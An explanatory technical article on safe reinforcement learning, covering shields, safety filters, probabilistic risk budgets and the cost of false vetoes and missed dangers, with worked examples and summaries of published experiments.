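# Whether a learned safety predictor can support a reinforcement learning agent without replacing its own learning

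## What is an external safety predictor, and when does it count as support?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and changes its behavior to collect more reward over time. This creates a safety problem because the agent normally finds out that an action is bad by taking it, and some actions do too much damage to be acceptable even once.

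A safety predictor is a module outside the agent, usually learned from data, that estimates whether an action in a given state will lead to harm. In many designs the predictor can veto an action and replace it with a fallback action, such as braking. The proposed action, which the agent's policy chose, may therefore differ from the executed action, which the environment received. The agent learns from what happens after the executed action, so the predictor affects what the agent learns as well as what it does.

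An external safety predictor is meant to support the agent by preventing accidents while the agent learns the task for itself. But it may replace part of that learning, leaving an agent that behaves well only because the predictor catches its mistakes.

### The basic concepts

The standard mathematical description of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In driving, a state might include the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and the actions might include braking and changing lanes. The agent usually does not know the transition function and has to learn from experience.

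A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For each state, it gives either a single action or a probability for each action, written π(a|s). In this setting, learning means changing the policy.

The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. In an example from the technical overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it lies 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it lies 17 steps ahead. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. That definition accounts for safety only if the designer has put safety into the reward, so we also need to define the best safe policy, which has the highest expected return among the policies that satisfy the safety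 requirement.

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with the correct action values for the optimal policy can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

Q-learning is a method for estimating those values. The agent keeps a running estimate for every state and action, and after each step moves the relevant one a fraction α of the way toward a new target:

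Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there. In a finite Markov decision process, the estimates approach the optimal values if α shrinks at a suitable rate and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A veto interferes with the second condition because it stops the agent from trying certain actions.

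Policy gradient methods directly adjust the policy's numerical parameters θ, often the weights of a neural network, in the direction that raises the expected return. For a single decision, that direction is the average of G · ∇ log π(a|s) over many trials, so actions followed by high returns become more probable. The formula assumes that the action a chosen by the policy is the one that produced the return G.

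### An example with three actions

A small example shows most of the problems in this subject. An agent can get from one place to another in three ways, each of which ends the episode at once. A long route gives a reward of 6 and a shortcut gives 10, and both are harmless. A jump gives 12 but ends in catastrophe with probability 0.9. The reward includes no penalty for the catastrophe, perhaps because the designer rewarded only early arrival. A safety predictor gives each action a danger score between 0 and 1 and vetoes every action whose score exceeds a threshold.

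| Action | Reward | True probability of catastrophe | Danger score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 6 | 0 | 0 | allowed | allowed |
| Shortcut | 10 | 0 | 0.3 | allowed | vetoed |
| Jump | 12 | 0.9 | 0.9 | vetoed | vetoed |

Without a predictor, Q-learning arrives at the values 6, 10 and 12, and the agent jumps. The best safe policy is to take the shortcut. The shortcut's true danger is zero, so the predictor's score for it is wrong, but this error has no effect at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.25, it causes a false veto, meaning that a safe action is blocked. At 0.95, the jump would be allowed, which is the opposite error, a missed danger.

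### Where the predictor can act

A predictor can enter the loop between agent and environment at four places. One is before the agent chooses an action, when the predictor removes the dangerous actions and the agent picks from the rest. Most authors call this masking, but the review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls it pre-shielding. Since the agent can only propose permitted actions, the action it proposes is always the one executed. However, the learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, and not every algorithm has a version that does.

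The predictor can also act after the agent has chosen, replacing a dangerous action with a fallback. This is easier to add to an existing agent because the agent's code can stay as it is. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list several sources for the fallback: a random action from the safe set, the output of a separate failsafe controller, or the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. They call the last of these projection and treat it as its own category. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which is easy to define for steering angles, but there may be no sensible distance between "brake" and "change lane".

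A third option is to leave the action alone and subtract a penalty from the reward. If the penalty for the jump in the example were 5 points, the reward for jumping would fall to 7, and an agent that maximized its reward would come to prefer the shortcut. The agent would still have to jump a few times to learn this. Designers can combine a penalty with a veto, and Krasowski and colleagues found that penalizing the agent each time the safety check intervened improved training in their experiments.

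Finally, the predictor's output can become part of what the agent observes. The agent sees a score of 0.9 for the jump and has to learn what to do with it. Nothing forces the agent to use the score, which will change its behavior only if the rewards give it a reason to avoid high scores.

Masking and replacement are both forms of veto, while a penalty or an extra observation leaves the final choice with the agent. The same distinction applies to language-model agents, which operate software or household devices through a series of steps. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had no predictions, agents that received predictions as advice, and agents whose actions had to pass a gate that returned risky ones for revision. For the model Qwen3.5-27B on digital office-style tasks, the score for keeping to safety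 rules was 76.8 out of 100 without predictions, 73.4 with advice and 85.1 with the gate. Task completion changed little (83.6, 84.4 and 82.4). On simulated household tasks, however, the gate did not increase the share of tasks that the same model completed with confirmed safety, which was 23.0% without predictions and 22.4% with the gate. Because the agents' models were held fixed, these results show how predictions affect an agent's choice of actions, but not what an agent would learn from months of training with such a gate.

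### Computed predictors and learned ones

Some safety predictors are calculated from a model of the environment and a precise specification of what must never happen. This is usually how designers build a shield, the formal-methods term for a module that masks or replaces unsafe actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains the basic procedure, which starts with a list of the forbidden states and adds every state from which the environment could force the agent into a state already on the list, until there are none left to add. An action is safe if it keeps the agent off the list whatever the environment does. If this worst-case standard would rule out too many actions, the shield can instead compute the probability that an action leads to a forbidden state within a certain number of steps, and block the action if that probability is above a threshold.

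The risk threshold matters even when the calculation is right. In a demonstration from the same article, a simulated drone had to deliver a package between buildings in gusty wind. A shield with a threshold of zero sent it the long way around and lowered its final reward. Thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls.

A computed shield can be designed to make only one kind of error. Krasowski and colleagues define a safety function that approves an action only after checking a set of future states that includes every state that could really occur. The function may reject safe actions, but it never approves an unsafe one. This guarantee holds only if the model covers everything in the real system that affects safety, and many real environments have no such model.

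A learned predictor needs examples instead of a model. It fits a function, typically a neural network, to records of what happened or to a person's labels, and extrapolates to situations outside that data. It can mistake safe situations for dangerous ones and dangerous situations for safe ones. These errors may be common where the agent goes, because a learning agent keeps moving into situations that nobody recorded. To recognize danger, the predictor also needs examples of danger, which somebody has to collect.

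The two kinds can overlap. The shield in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) predicts several steps ahead using a model of the world, which may be a simulator or may be learned during training. If the model is learned, the shield's calculation depends on it, and it seems fair to expect errors of both kinds. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) keeps the parts separate, with a learned component that ranks the candidate actions and a model-based shield for each type of robot outside the learned system.

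### Two early learned systems, both for driving

Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016), in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, trained an agent to steer a car in the racing game Assetto Corsa from screen images alone. The car drove at a constant 50 km/h on a road without traffic, and the agent could steer left, steer right or do nothing. To provide training data for the predictor, a human instructor drove the car, deliberately alternating between proper driving and driving on or beyond the edge of the road. Images from proper driving were labeled 1 and the others −1, and a neural network, the safety network, learned to predict these labels. During the agent's training, whenever the network's output fell below a threshold, a safe driving policy trained to imitate about two hours of human driving took control until the danger had passed. Because the network scored states rather than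 actions, the safe policy could take over only after the agent had got into a risky position.

Hilleli and El-Yaniv counted accidents per epoch, an epoch being 15,000 frames, over roughly four days of game time.

| Agent | Epochs 0–3 | 3–12 | 12–39 | 39–120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 116.6 | 104.7 | 68.5 | 41 |
| Starting weights from imitation | 67 | 65.3 | 68.1 | 44.5 |
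| Imitation weights and safety module | 47 | 46.1 | 36.1 | 23.3 |

The head start from imitation was gone by the third period, when both agents without a safety module had about 68 accidents per epoch. The module's advantage lasted, and in the final period it reduced accidents by nearly half. Some accidents still happened, which is unsurprising because both the detector and the fallback policy were learned. The agent with the module ended with a higher reward than the fallback policy, so the module did not limit the agent to that policy's level. The comparison somewhat favors the agent, though, because the reward was for staying in one particular lane, which the fallback policy had never learned to do from imitation.

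It is less clear what the agent had learned about safety. All the counts in the bottom row come from runs in which the module could take over the driving, so a lower count may mean that the agent drove better or only that the module intervened often. Hilleli and El-Yaniv report that the fraction of takeovers fell during training, which they interpret as growing skill. This is reasonable indirect evidence, but they report no direct test in which the trained agent drove with the module switched off.

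*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that drove on a simulated three-lane highway with up to six cars around it. The agent had two safety modules. The first was a handcrafted rule that checked the gap to other vehicles and replaced a risky action with a safer one, such as hard braking. The second was a recurrent neural network (a type suited to sequences) that learned to predict the next several states. If any predicted state broke the gap rule, the agent received a large negative reward, but the network did not control the car.

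Baheri and colleagues write that such a network could serve "as a complementary safety model to the RL algorithm", and their design fits that description. The network acts only through the reward, so the agent's own policy can incorporate what the network has learned. In 3,000 evaluation runs after training, the version with both the network and a handcrafted rule had significantly fewer collisions than the version with the rule alone. Because both versions included the rule, the comparison does not show how the agent would have driven without it.

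### Three tests of support

The word "complementary" needs a definition that experiments can test. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) offers a starting point. It reviews methods in which an agent receives help from a person, another program or a stock of earlier experience, and treats this help as a supplement to what the agent learns from the environment. In this framework, an agent without help should still explore and pursue its goal as any reinforcement learning agent would. This is a sensible minimum, but it is too weak for a safety predictor because an agent could meet it and still soon crash.

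Three stricter tests are more useful. An agent and its predictor pass the convergence test if the value estimates or the policy approach a stable result during training. They pass the optimality test if the executed policy, meaning the behavior that the agent and the predictor produce together, is the best safe policy. They pass the independence test if the agent's own policy stays safe once the predictor is removed.

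*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that algorithms which converge on ordinary Markov decision processes also converge with a shield, as long as the shield's corrections stay fixed. This guarantees only that learning reaches a stable result, though it can be mistaken for a guarantee of good behavior.

The three-action example shows that an agent can pass some of these tests without passing the others. With masking at a threshold of 0.25, Q-learning settles on the long route. It passes the convergence test but fails the optimality test, because the long route earns 4 fewer points per episode than the shortcut. With a threshold of 0.5, it settles on the shortcut and passes both. That does not settle the independence test, because the agent has never tried the jump, has no evidence against it, and would receive 12 points the first time it did. An agent that switched forever between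 the long route and the shortcut would fail the convergence and optimality tests, but it would be safe with or without the predictor.

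## Does learning under vetoes reach the best safe policy if the predictor is always right?

In theory, learning under vetoes does reach the best safe policy, as long as the agent always runs with the predictor and the predictor's rule for replacing actions never changes. Vetoes prevent the exploration that Q-learning's convergence guarantee requires, so the proofs treat the predictor as part of the environment. The agent can still propose every action, and when it proposes a dangerous one, it learns from the result of the predictor's replacement.

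### Shield and environment as one process

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to computed shields. The designer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold now, next or always. A finite-state machine can then follow events and enter an error state as soon as something violates the requirement. A second machine, the abstraction, describes how the environment can respond to each action. It may leave out detail, but it must include every behavior possible in the real environment.

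Their running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 liters. Up to 1 liter per second flows out, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 liters per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent tries to save energy without being told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The shield keeps the tank within its limits. It blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 liters, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 liters while nothing flows out.

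To compute the shield, Alshiekh and colleagues combine the two machines into a game between the agent and the environment. The game for the water tank has 602 states. The backward calculation from the previous section finds the states from which the agent can avoid the error state forever. The shield permits exactly the actions that are sure to lead to another such state.

The convergence argument pairs every state of the environment with every state of the shield. For the tank, a pair might be a water level and the number of seconds since the valve last moved. If the shield masks dangerous actions, the agent can't choose them, and the other actions work as before. If it replaces them, proposing a dangerous action has the same consequences as its fallback action. In both designs, the probabilities for the next pair depend only on the current pair and the proposed action. The shield and environment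 together are therefore an ordinary Markov decision process, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the product, and any algorithm that converges on all Markov decision processes converges on this one too.

The argument needs a fixed rule for choosing fallback actions. The rule may be random and may depend on the environment's state, the shield's state and the agent's proposed action, but its probabilities must stay constant over time. If they changed, the same proposal in the same situation would have different consequences early and late in training, and the agent would have no single process to learn. A predictor that keeps learning alongside the agent breaks this condition.

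The agent must also observe the shield's state wherever that state affects what happens. Suppose the tank holds 50 liters and the agent proposes to close the valve. The proposal takes effect if the valve opened three seconds ago, but not if it opened one second ago. An agent that observed only the water level could get different results from the same observation and action, so the process would not be Markov in its observations. For simple requirements such as "never touch a wall", the agent does not need to observe the shield's state separately, provided that its current observation also determines the state of the abstraction.

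### What the agent converges to

This learning process converges to the best policy the shield permits. Whether that is also the best safe policy depends on how much the shield forbids. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields satisfy minimal interference. For every action the shield blocks, there is an environment, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which the action creates some probability of a later violation whatever the agent does next. No shield with the same information could therefore have allowed the action and still guaranteed safety.

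However, the real environment may be milder than the worst case the abstraction allows. The pipe in the example might never deliver more than 1.5 liters per second, although the abstraction allows for 2. Three seconds of inflow would then add at most 4.5 liters, and the agent could safely open the valve at a level of 95. The shield would still block this, which would be a false veto even though the shield interferes as little as its information allows. If the cheapest way to run the heater involved such high levels, the agent would never find it. Minimal interference gives the best safe policy only if the abstraction is exact in everything that affects safety.

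### Four experiments with shields

Alshiekh and colleagues tried their shields on four problems. In two small grid worlds, a robot had to visit colored regions in a given order. One grid had 9 by 9 squares, with walls to avoid and bombs that the robot could not stay on for more than two steps in a row. The other had 15 by 9 squares and an opponent circling the middle. The abstractions were exact, and computing each shield took two seconds or less. The agents used Q-learning with a table of values. Only the agents without a shield received negative rewards, and the shielded agents tended to learn faster.

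On the larger grid, though, only one version of the shielded agent found the optimal path. At each step, this agent submitted a ranked list of three actions and the shield executed the first safe one, with no penalty for vetoed proposals. Agents that proposed a single action, or that received penalties, settled on longer or otherwise worse paths. The ranked list probably helped because it let the agent update up to four action values in one step. These results show that an exact shield can leave an agent with a suboptimal policy after a realistic amount of training. They are consistent with the convergence argument, which concerns unlimited training.

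In the driving problem, a car had to circle a block clockwise without hitting a wall. The agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates action values with a neural network instead of a table. Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of the simulation. With a shield and no penalties, it learned faster and never crashed. The third problem was the Atari game *Seaquest*, where the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing when it had plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The shielded agent followed both rules throughout and scored about as well as the unshielded one. The results on these two problems are encouraging, but they do not test the theory that a shield preserves convergence guarantees, because deep Q-networks have no general convergence guarantee.

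The water tank is a better test because the problem is small and the agents stored their values in a table. Q-learning and the closely related SARSA both reached an optimal policy with and without the shield, but took significantly less time with it.

### The perfect filter

A finite-state abstraction is awkward for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines safety directly on the environment's states and examines what a filter must do for the agent to reach the best safe policy.

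They begin with a failure set F, which contains the states that must never occur. A function g gives the safety margin of each state, and F consists of the states where it is negative:

F = { s : g(s) < 0 }

For a robot among obstacles, g might be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a small clearance. An agent outside F may already be unable to avoid entering it. For example, a car one meter from a wall at high speed has not failed yet but can no longer stop. Oh and colleagues therefore define Ω*, the largest set of states outside F in which the agent can remain forever, whatever chance events occur. From any state outside Ω*, every fixed policy has a nonzero probability of failure. If some policy had zero probability of failure from such a state, adding all the states it might visit to Ω* would give a larger set with the same property, but Ω* is already the largest.

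An action is safe in a state of Ω* if every next state it could produce is also in Ω*, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving Ω* makes an action unsafe. A_safe(s) is the set of safe actions in state s, and a safe policy always chooses from this set.

A safety filter φ takes a state and a proposed action and returns the action to execute. It is perfect if it meets two conditions in every state of Ω*:

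- φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every action a, so whatever the agent proposes, the executed action is safe.
- φ(s, a) = a for every a in A_safe(s), so the filter never changes a safe action.

The definition does not specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one. The filtered environment is the original one with every proposal passed through φ, so its transition probabilities are P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and its rewards are r(s, φ(s, a)). The agent stores its own proposal with the consequences of the executed action. This is one of several ways to credit a replaced action.

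The main theorem of Oh and colleagues has three parts:

- **Safety.** During training, the agent never leaves Ω*, whichever learning algorithm it uses and however bad its current policy is.
- **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with constant rules and bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment.
- **Optimality.** If a policy comes within ε of the highest possible return in the filtered environment, then the executed policy, meaning the same policy with the filter still attached, is safe and comes within ε of the best safe policy in the original environment.

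### Why the optimal values coincide

Safety follows from the first condition on the filter, since each executed action keeps the state in Ω*. Convergence follows by the same reasoning as for shields, because when φ is constant, the filtered environment is itself a Markov decision process with constant rules and bounded rewards. Proving optimality takes more work and uses the Bellman operator, a standard tool for defining optimal values.

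Suppose that V(s) is a guess at the return an agent can expect from state s. The Bellman operator turns this guess into a new one by looking one step ahead. For each action, it adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, and then it takes the maximum over the actions. For the filtered environment, where the agent may propose anything, the new guess is

max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }, where s′ follows from executing φ(s, a).

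For the original environment with only safe actions allowed, it is

max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }, where s′ follows from executing a.

These two maxima are equal because they are taken over the same set of values. The filter's outputs are always safe, and it leaves every safe action unchanged, so as a runs through all the actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones. The two operators are therefore the same.

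Applying the operator to two different guesses at the value function shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its former size, so they cannot both stay unchanged. Exactly one guess stays unchanged, and it is the optimal value function. Since the two operators are identical, the optimal values in the filtered environment equal the values of the best safe policy in every state of Ω*. The filtered environment computes its rewards from the executed actions, so a policy earns the same return there as the policy and filter earn together in the original environment.

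In the three-action example from the previous section, the long route is worth 6, the shortcut is worth 10, and the filter replaces the jump with a fallback action. Proposing the jump is therefore worth 6 if the fallback is the long route and 10 if it is the shortcut. Either way, the best proposal is worth 10, the same as the best safe policy. But if the fallback is the shortcut, proposing the jump is as good as proposing the shortcut, so an agent with an optimal policy might propose the jump every time. The theorem guarantees that the executed actions are safe and optimal, but it does not determine what the agent would do without the filter.

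The second condition on the filter matters because a false veto can keep the agent from the best safe policy, as it did in this example at the threshold of 0.25. To avoid this, the filter only has to always allow the actions of at least one best safe policy, so it doesn't have to be perfect. A filter that blocked both the jump and the long route would make a false veto, but the agent would still find the shortcut.

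Oh and colleagues present their theorem as the first proof that filtering need not lower the performance an agent eventually reaches. For a finite problem with an exact abstraction, the product argument and minimal interference nearly imply the same conclusion, although Alshiekh and colleagues do not state it as a theorem. Oh and colleagues extend the result to continuous states and actions, and show that the filter has to know the largest safe set, not just some safe set.

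### What the theorem assumes

Every training episode must begin in Ω*. The guarantee does not cover a robot that starts out sliding toward a cliff, since it may have no way to avoid falling. Ω* must also contain at least one state. If gusts of wind had even a tiny probability of overturning a drone in every position, no state would be safe forever, so Ω* would be empty and the theorem would not apply.

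The environment has to behave the same way throughout training, and the rewards have to stay within fixed limits. Both conditions are common in reinforcement learning theory, but the first excludes traffic whose drivers gradually adapt to the agent, unless the state includes whatever the adaptation depends on.

The learning algorithm's own requirements, such as Q-learning's conditions on step size and exploration, also still apply. Exploration is safe because the filter blocks a dangerous action however often the agent proposes it.

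The most demanding assumption is that a perfect filter exists and never changes. Dynamic programming can compute such a filter to any desired resolution, but according to Oh and colleagues it does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions. Larger problems need an approximate filter, usually a learned one, and the theorem does not bound the effect of approximation errors. It also does not establish how quickly the agent learns, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work.

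The theorem is relevant to a practical complaint about safety filters. Earlier studies in control found that a policy unaware of its filter may keep attempting unsafe actions, making the system oscillate as the filter repeatedly intervenes. Any reward lost this way lowers the policy's return in the filtered environment, so a policy that is optimal there loses none. An agent trained without the filter and given it only afterwards has no such guarantee, which is why Oh and colleagues recommend using the same filter in training and in operation.

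### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. The robot was a small car with two driven wheels. In the *Goal* task, it had to reach a fixed position without hitting any of four pillars or crossing the square wall around the area. In the *Circle* task, it had to drive as fast as possible along a circle without crossing the wall.

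These tasks had 72 and 40 observation dimensions, far too many for an exact filter. The researchers instead used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy that tried to keep the car safe and a function that estimated how safe each state was. They built two filters from these. The value-based filter used the safety estimate to decide whether to allow an action. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action if the simulated car stopped without failing. A stopped car is known to be safe in these tasks, so a successful simulation proves that the agent can still reach safety after taking the action.

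Agents under both filters learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for continuous actions. One comparison agent used SAC without a filter, and its episodes ended whenever it violated a safety rule. The other used constrained policy optimization (CPO), which maximizes the return subject to a limit on expected violations. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on *Goal* and 150,000 on *Circle*.

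| Method | Violations during training | Return on *Goal* | Return on *Circle* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | none | same level as the other SAC agents | highest |
| SAC, value-based filter | some, but fewer than either agent without a filter | same level as the other SAC agents | similar to unfiltered SAC |
| SAC, no filter | second most on *Goal*, most on *Circle* | same level as the filtered agents | similar to the value-based filter |
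| CPO | most on *Goal*, second most on *Circle* | much lower at first, equal after longer training | very low at first, similar to unfiltered SAC after longer training |

On *Circle*, the agent with the rollout-based filter also learned substantially faster than the others. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because the task rewards speed close to a wall. An unfiltered agent spends much of its training crashing, while the filter keeps an agent on useful trajectories. On *Goal*, the shortest path is often safe, and the filter made less difference to the speed of learning.

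These results fit the theorem, but they test it only loosely. The rollout-based filter does not meet the definition of a perfect filter. It never approves an action without a proven way to stay safe afterwards, but it may block a safe action because this particular fallback policy fails to stop the car within 100 steps. The return of the best safe policy on these tasks is also unknown, so matching or beating two other algorithms does not show that the agents reached that return.

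The violation counts also cover only the training of the task policies, not the earlier work of building the filters. Training the safety policy took 2 million steps, 20 times as many as training on *Goal*. The researchers tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the highest return and the fewest violations, which makes that filter look somewhat better than it should. The experiments are good evidence that a filter need not hold an agent back if researchers can first prepare it in a simulator.

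### When some risk is allowed

Requiring zero risk simplifies the mathematics, because whether an action is safe depends only on the current state. Many real tasks cannot be done without some risk, and their designers would rather keep the total probability of a catastrophe below some limit p. Whether an action is acceptable then depends on how much risk the agent takes at other times.

Suppose a delivery robot makes two trips over the same river, and its total risk of ending in the water must not exceed p = 0.1. On each trip it can take a shortcut, which earns 1 point but has a 0.1 probability of ending in the water, or a safe detour, which earns nothing. Rewards on the second trip are discounted by a factor of 0.9. A filter that blocks any action with a risk above 0.05 blocks the shortcut on both trips, so the robot earns nothing. If the filter's threshold is 0.1, the robot may take the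 shortcut twice, for a total risk of 0.19. The best policy within the limit is to take the shortcut on the first trip and the detour on the second, which earns 1 point at a total risk of 0.1.

A robot that sees only its position cannot follow this policy, because the river looks the same on both trips. At best, it can choose the shortcut with a probability of about 0.51 each time, which keeps the risk at 0.1 but earns only about 0.95 points. It loses points by spreading the risk across both trips instead of taking it early, because later rewards count for less while later catastrophes count in full. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this mismatch as the reason an optimal policy that depends only on the current state may not exist.

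Their solution is to add the remaining risk budget to the state. The agent now sees a pair (s, q), where q is the highest probability of catastrophe still allowed from here on. With each action, it also assigns a budget to each possible next state. The shield requires the average of these budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, to be at most q. It also requires each state's budget to be at least β(s), an upper estimate of the lowest risk achievable from that state. β is always 1 for a catastrophic state.

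In the river example, the robot starts with q = 0.1. Taking the shortcut uses up the whole budget, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q′ ≤ 0.1 only if the next budget q′ is 0. The robot is then in the state "at the river with no budget" on its second trip and has to take the detour. If it takes the detour first, it can keep its 0.1 for the second trip. The state now contains everything the decision depends on, so ordinary reinforcement learning can solve the problem.

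Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that depends only on this extended state and obeys the shield keeps the total risk within p. They also prove that if β is exact, the optimal policy under the shield is the best of all policies within the limit, including those that depend on the entire history. If β is slightly too high, the agent loses some reward, but the loss vanishes as β approaches the true value, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below p. To compute β, the designer must know the transition probabilities that matter for safety.

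Larger sets of states and actions can slow learning. In experiments with gridworlds, a media-streaming task and a version of *Pac-Man*, the shielded agent stayed within its risk limit, set between 0.001 and 0.05, throughout training. It usually converged slightly more slowly than the same algorithm without a shield. The difference in speed was much larger in two tasks where the agent had to get past a field of lava. The unshielded agent immediately learned to go straight across, while the shielded agent had to discover the bridge or a way around. CPO and another constrained method seemed to learn the safety limit, but neither maximized the reward in every task.

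Later work relaxes the need to know the probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates a range for each probability from samples and builds the shield for the worst case within those ranges. With high confidence, the shield is safe from the start. It becomes less restrictive as more samples narrow the ranges, so the agent can again reach the best safe policy in the limit. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) divides the total risk into allowances for individual steps and learns a backup policy that takes over when an action would exceed the step's allowance. This is simpler than letting the agent manage a risk budget, but it can reduce reward. In the river example, an even split would allow a risk of 0.05 per trip and rule out the shortcut both times.

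Errors in a learned risk estimate weaken the safety guarantee. *ProSh* (2025) gives a bound for a shield meant to keep the expected discounted cost of safety violations to at most d. If the estimates are off by at most Δ, the agent needs a starting budget of d + 2Δ to guarantee that the best policy remains available. Its actual cost can then reach d + 2Δ + Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99, the cost can exceed d by up to 102Δ.

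## What do false vetoes and missed dangers cost?

The agent's learning can converge even when the safety predictor is wrong. The convergence argument in the previous section requires the predictor's rule to stay fixed and always leave the agent some action, but the rule doesn't have to be accurate. For example, if the predictor randomly replaced the agent's proposals with braking, with a fixed probability, the agent would still be learning in an ordinary Markov decision process.

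A false veto can keep the agent from converging to the best safe policy, and a missed danger can let it converge to an unsafe one. The perfect filter that Oh and colleagues define makes neither error, so the agent loses no performance in the long run. Real predictors make both errors, and moving the threshold to reduce one usually increases the other.

### The loss from false vetoes

Let π* be the best safe policy and π̂ the best policy that the predictor permits, which is the one the agent converges to. The performance difference lemma, a standard identity in reinforcement learning, compares their expected returns J:

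J(π*) − J(π̂) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ Q̂(s, π*(s)) − V̂(s) ]

V̂(s) is the expected return from state s under π̂. Q̂(s, π*(s)) is the expected return from taking the best safe policy's action once in s, even if the predictor would veto it, and then following π̂. The difference in the brackets is the advantage of taking that action once. E averages this advantage over the states that π* visits, with later visits counting for less, and 1/(1 − γ) is the sum of the discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + ….

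In a state where the predictor permits the best safe policy's action, the bracket is zero or negative, because π̂ already chooses the best permitted action. Only states with a veto can contribute to the loss. Let p be the share of its discounted time that π* spends in states where the predictor vetoes its action, and let D be the largest advantage lost in any of them. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ pD / (1 − γ).

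For example, with γ = 0.99 the discount weights add up to 100. If p = 0.01, the vetoes affect the equivalent of one undiscounted step. If each veto reduces the return from that step by at most D = 0.5, the agent's total return falls by at most 0.5.

The three-action example has one decision per episode, so the loss is the advantage lost at that decision, which is 4 points at a threshold of 0.25. More training does not reduce this loss, because the agent is never allowed to take the shortcut and so never collects the evidence that would show the veto was a mistake.

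The bound depends on the predictor's errors along the best safe policy's path, not on its average error rate. If a warehouse robot's predictor is wrong about 200 of 1,000 locations, none of them on the best route, then p is zero and the robot loses nothing. Another predictor might wrongly veto a single doorway, an error rate of 0.1%, but if every route to the goal leads through that doorway, the robot never arrives. The agent also loses little from a veto when it has an alternative that is nearly as good, because D is then small.

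This makes the harm from false vetoes hard to estimate in advance. A high test score is reassuring only if the test set resembles the situations the best safe policy would encounter, which nobody knows before training. Recordings of a competent human doing the task might be a reasonable substitute, because a predictor that vetoes many of that person's actions will probably veto many of the best policy's too.

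### How missed dangers add up

Suppose that at each step there is a probability of 0.001 that the agent proposes a dangerous action and the predictor lets it through. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one missed danger in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The chance that the agent has executed at least one dangerous action is about 10% after 100 steps and above 99.99% after 10,000. The *Goal* task in the Safety Gymnasium experiments took 100,000 training steps, so at this rate an agent would execute about 100 dangerous actions while learning it.

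In practice, the steps are not independent. A predictor that fails to recognize a certain hazard will probably fail each time the agent meets it, and the reward may lead the agent to meet it often. In the three-action example, a threshold of 0.95 allows the jump, and Q-learning then converges to jumping in every episode. A predictor with an excellent average record could still produce this result if its one mistake were about the action with the highest reward.

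Even if misses are not independent, the probability of at least one missed danger is at most the sum of the probabilities at the individual steps. For 1,000 steps with a probability of 0.001 each, that sum is 1, so the bound gives no useful limit. To guarantee a probability of at most 1% over 1,000 steps, a designer needs a probability of at most 0.00001 per step.

### Why most vetoes may be wrong

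Dangerous proposals are usually rare, so even an accurate predictor can veto more safe actions than dangerous ones. Suppose a predictor vetoes 99% of dangerous actions (its sensitivity) and allows 99% of safe ones (its specificity), and one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous. A million proposals then divide as follows.

| | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoed | 990 | 9,990 |
| Allowed | 10 | 989,010 |
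| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

Of the predictor's 10,980 vetoes, 990 are correct, or about 9%. If only one in 10,000 of the agent's proposed actions were dangerous, that share would fall to about 1%. At the original rate of danger, the predictor would need a specificity of about 99.9% for half of its vetoes to be correct.

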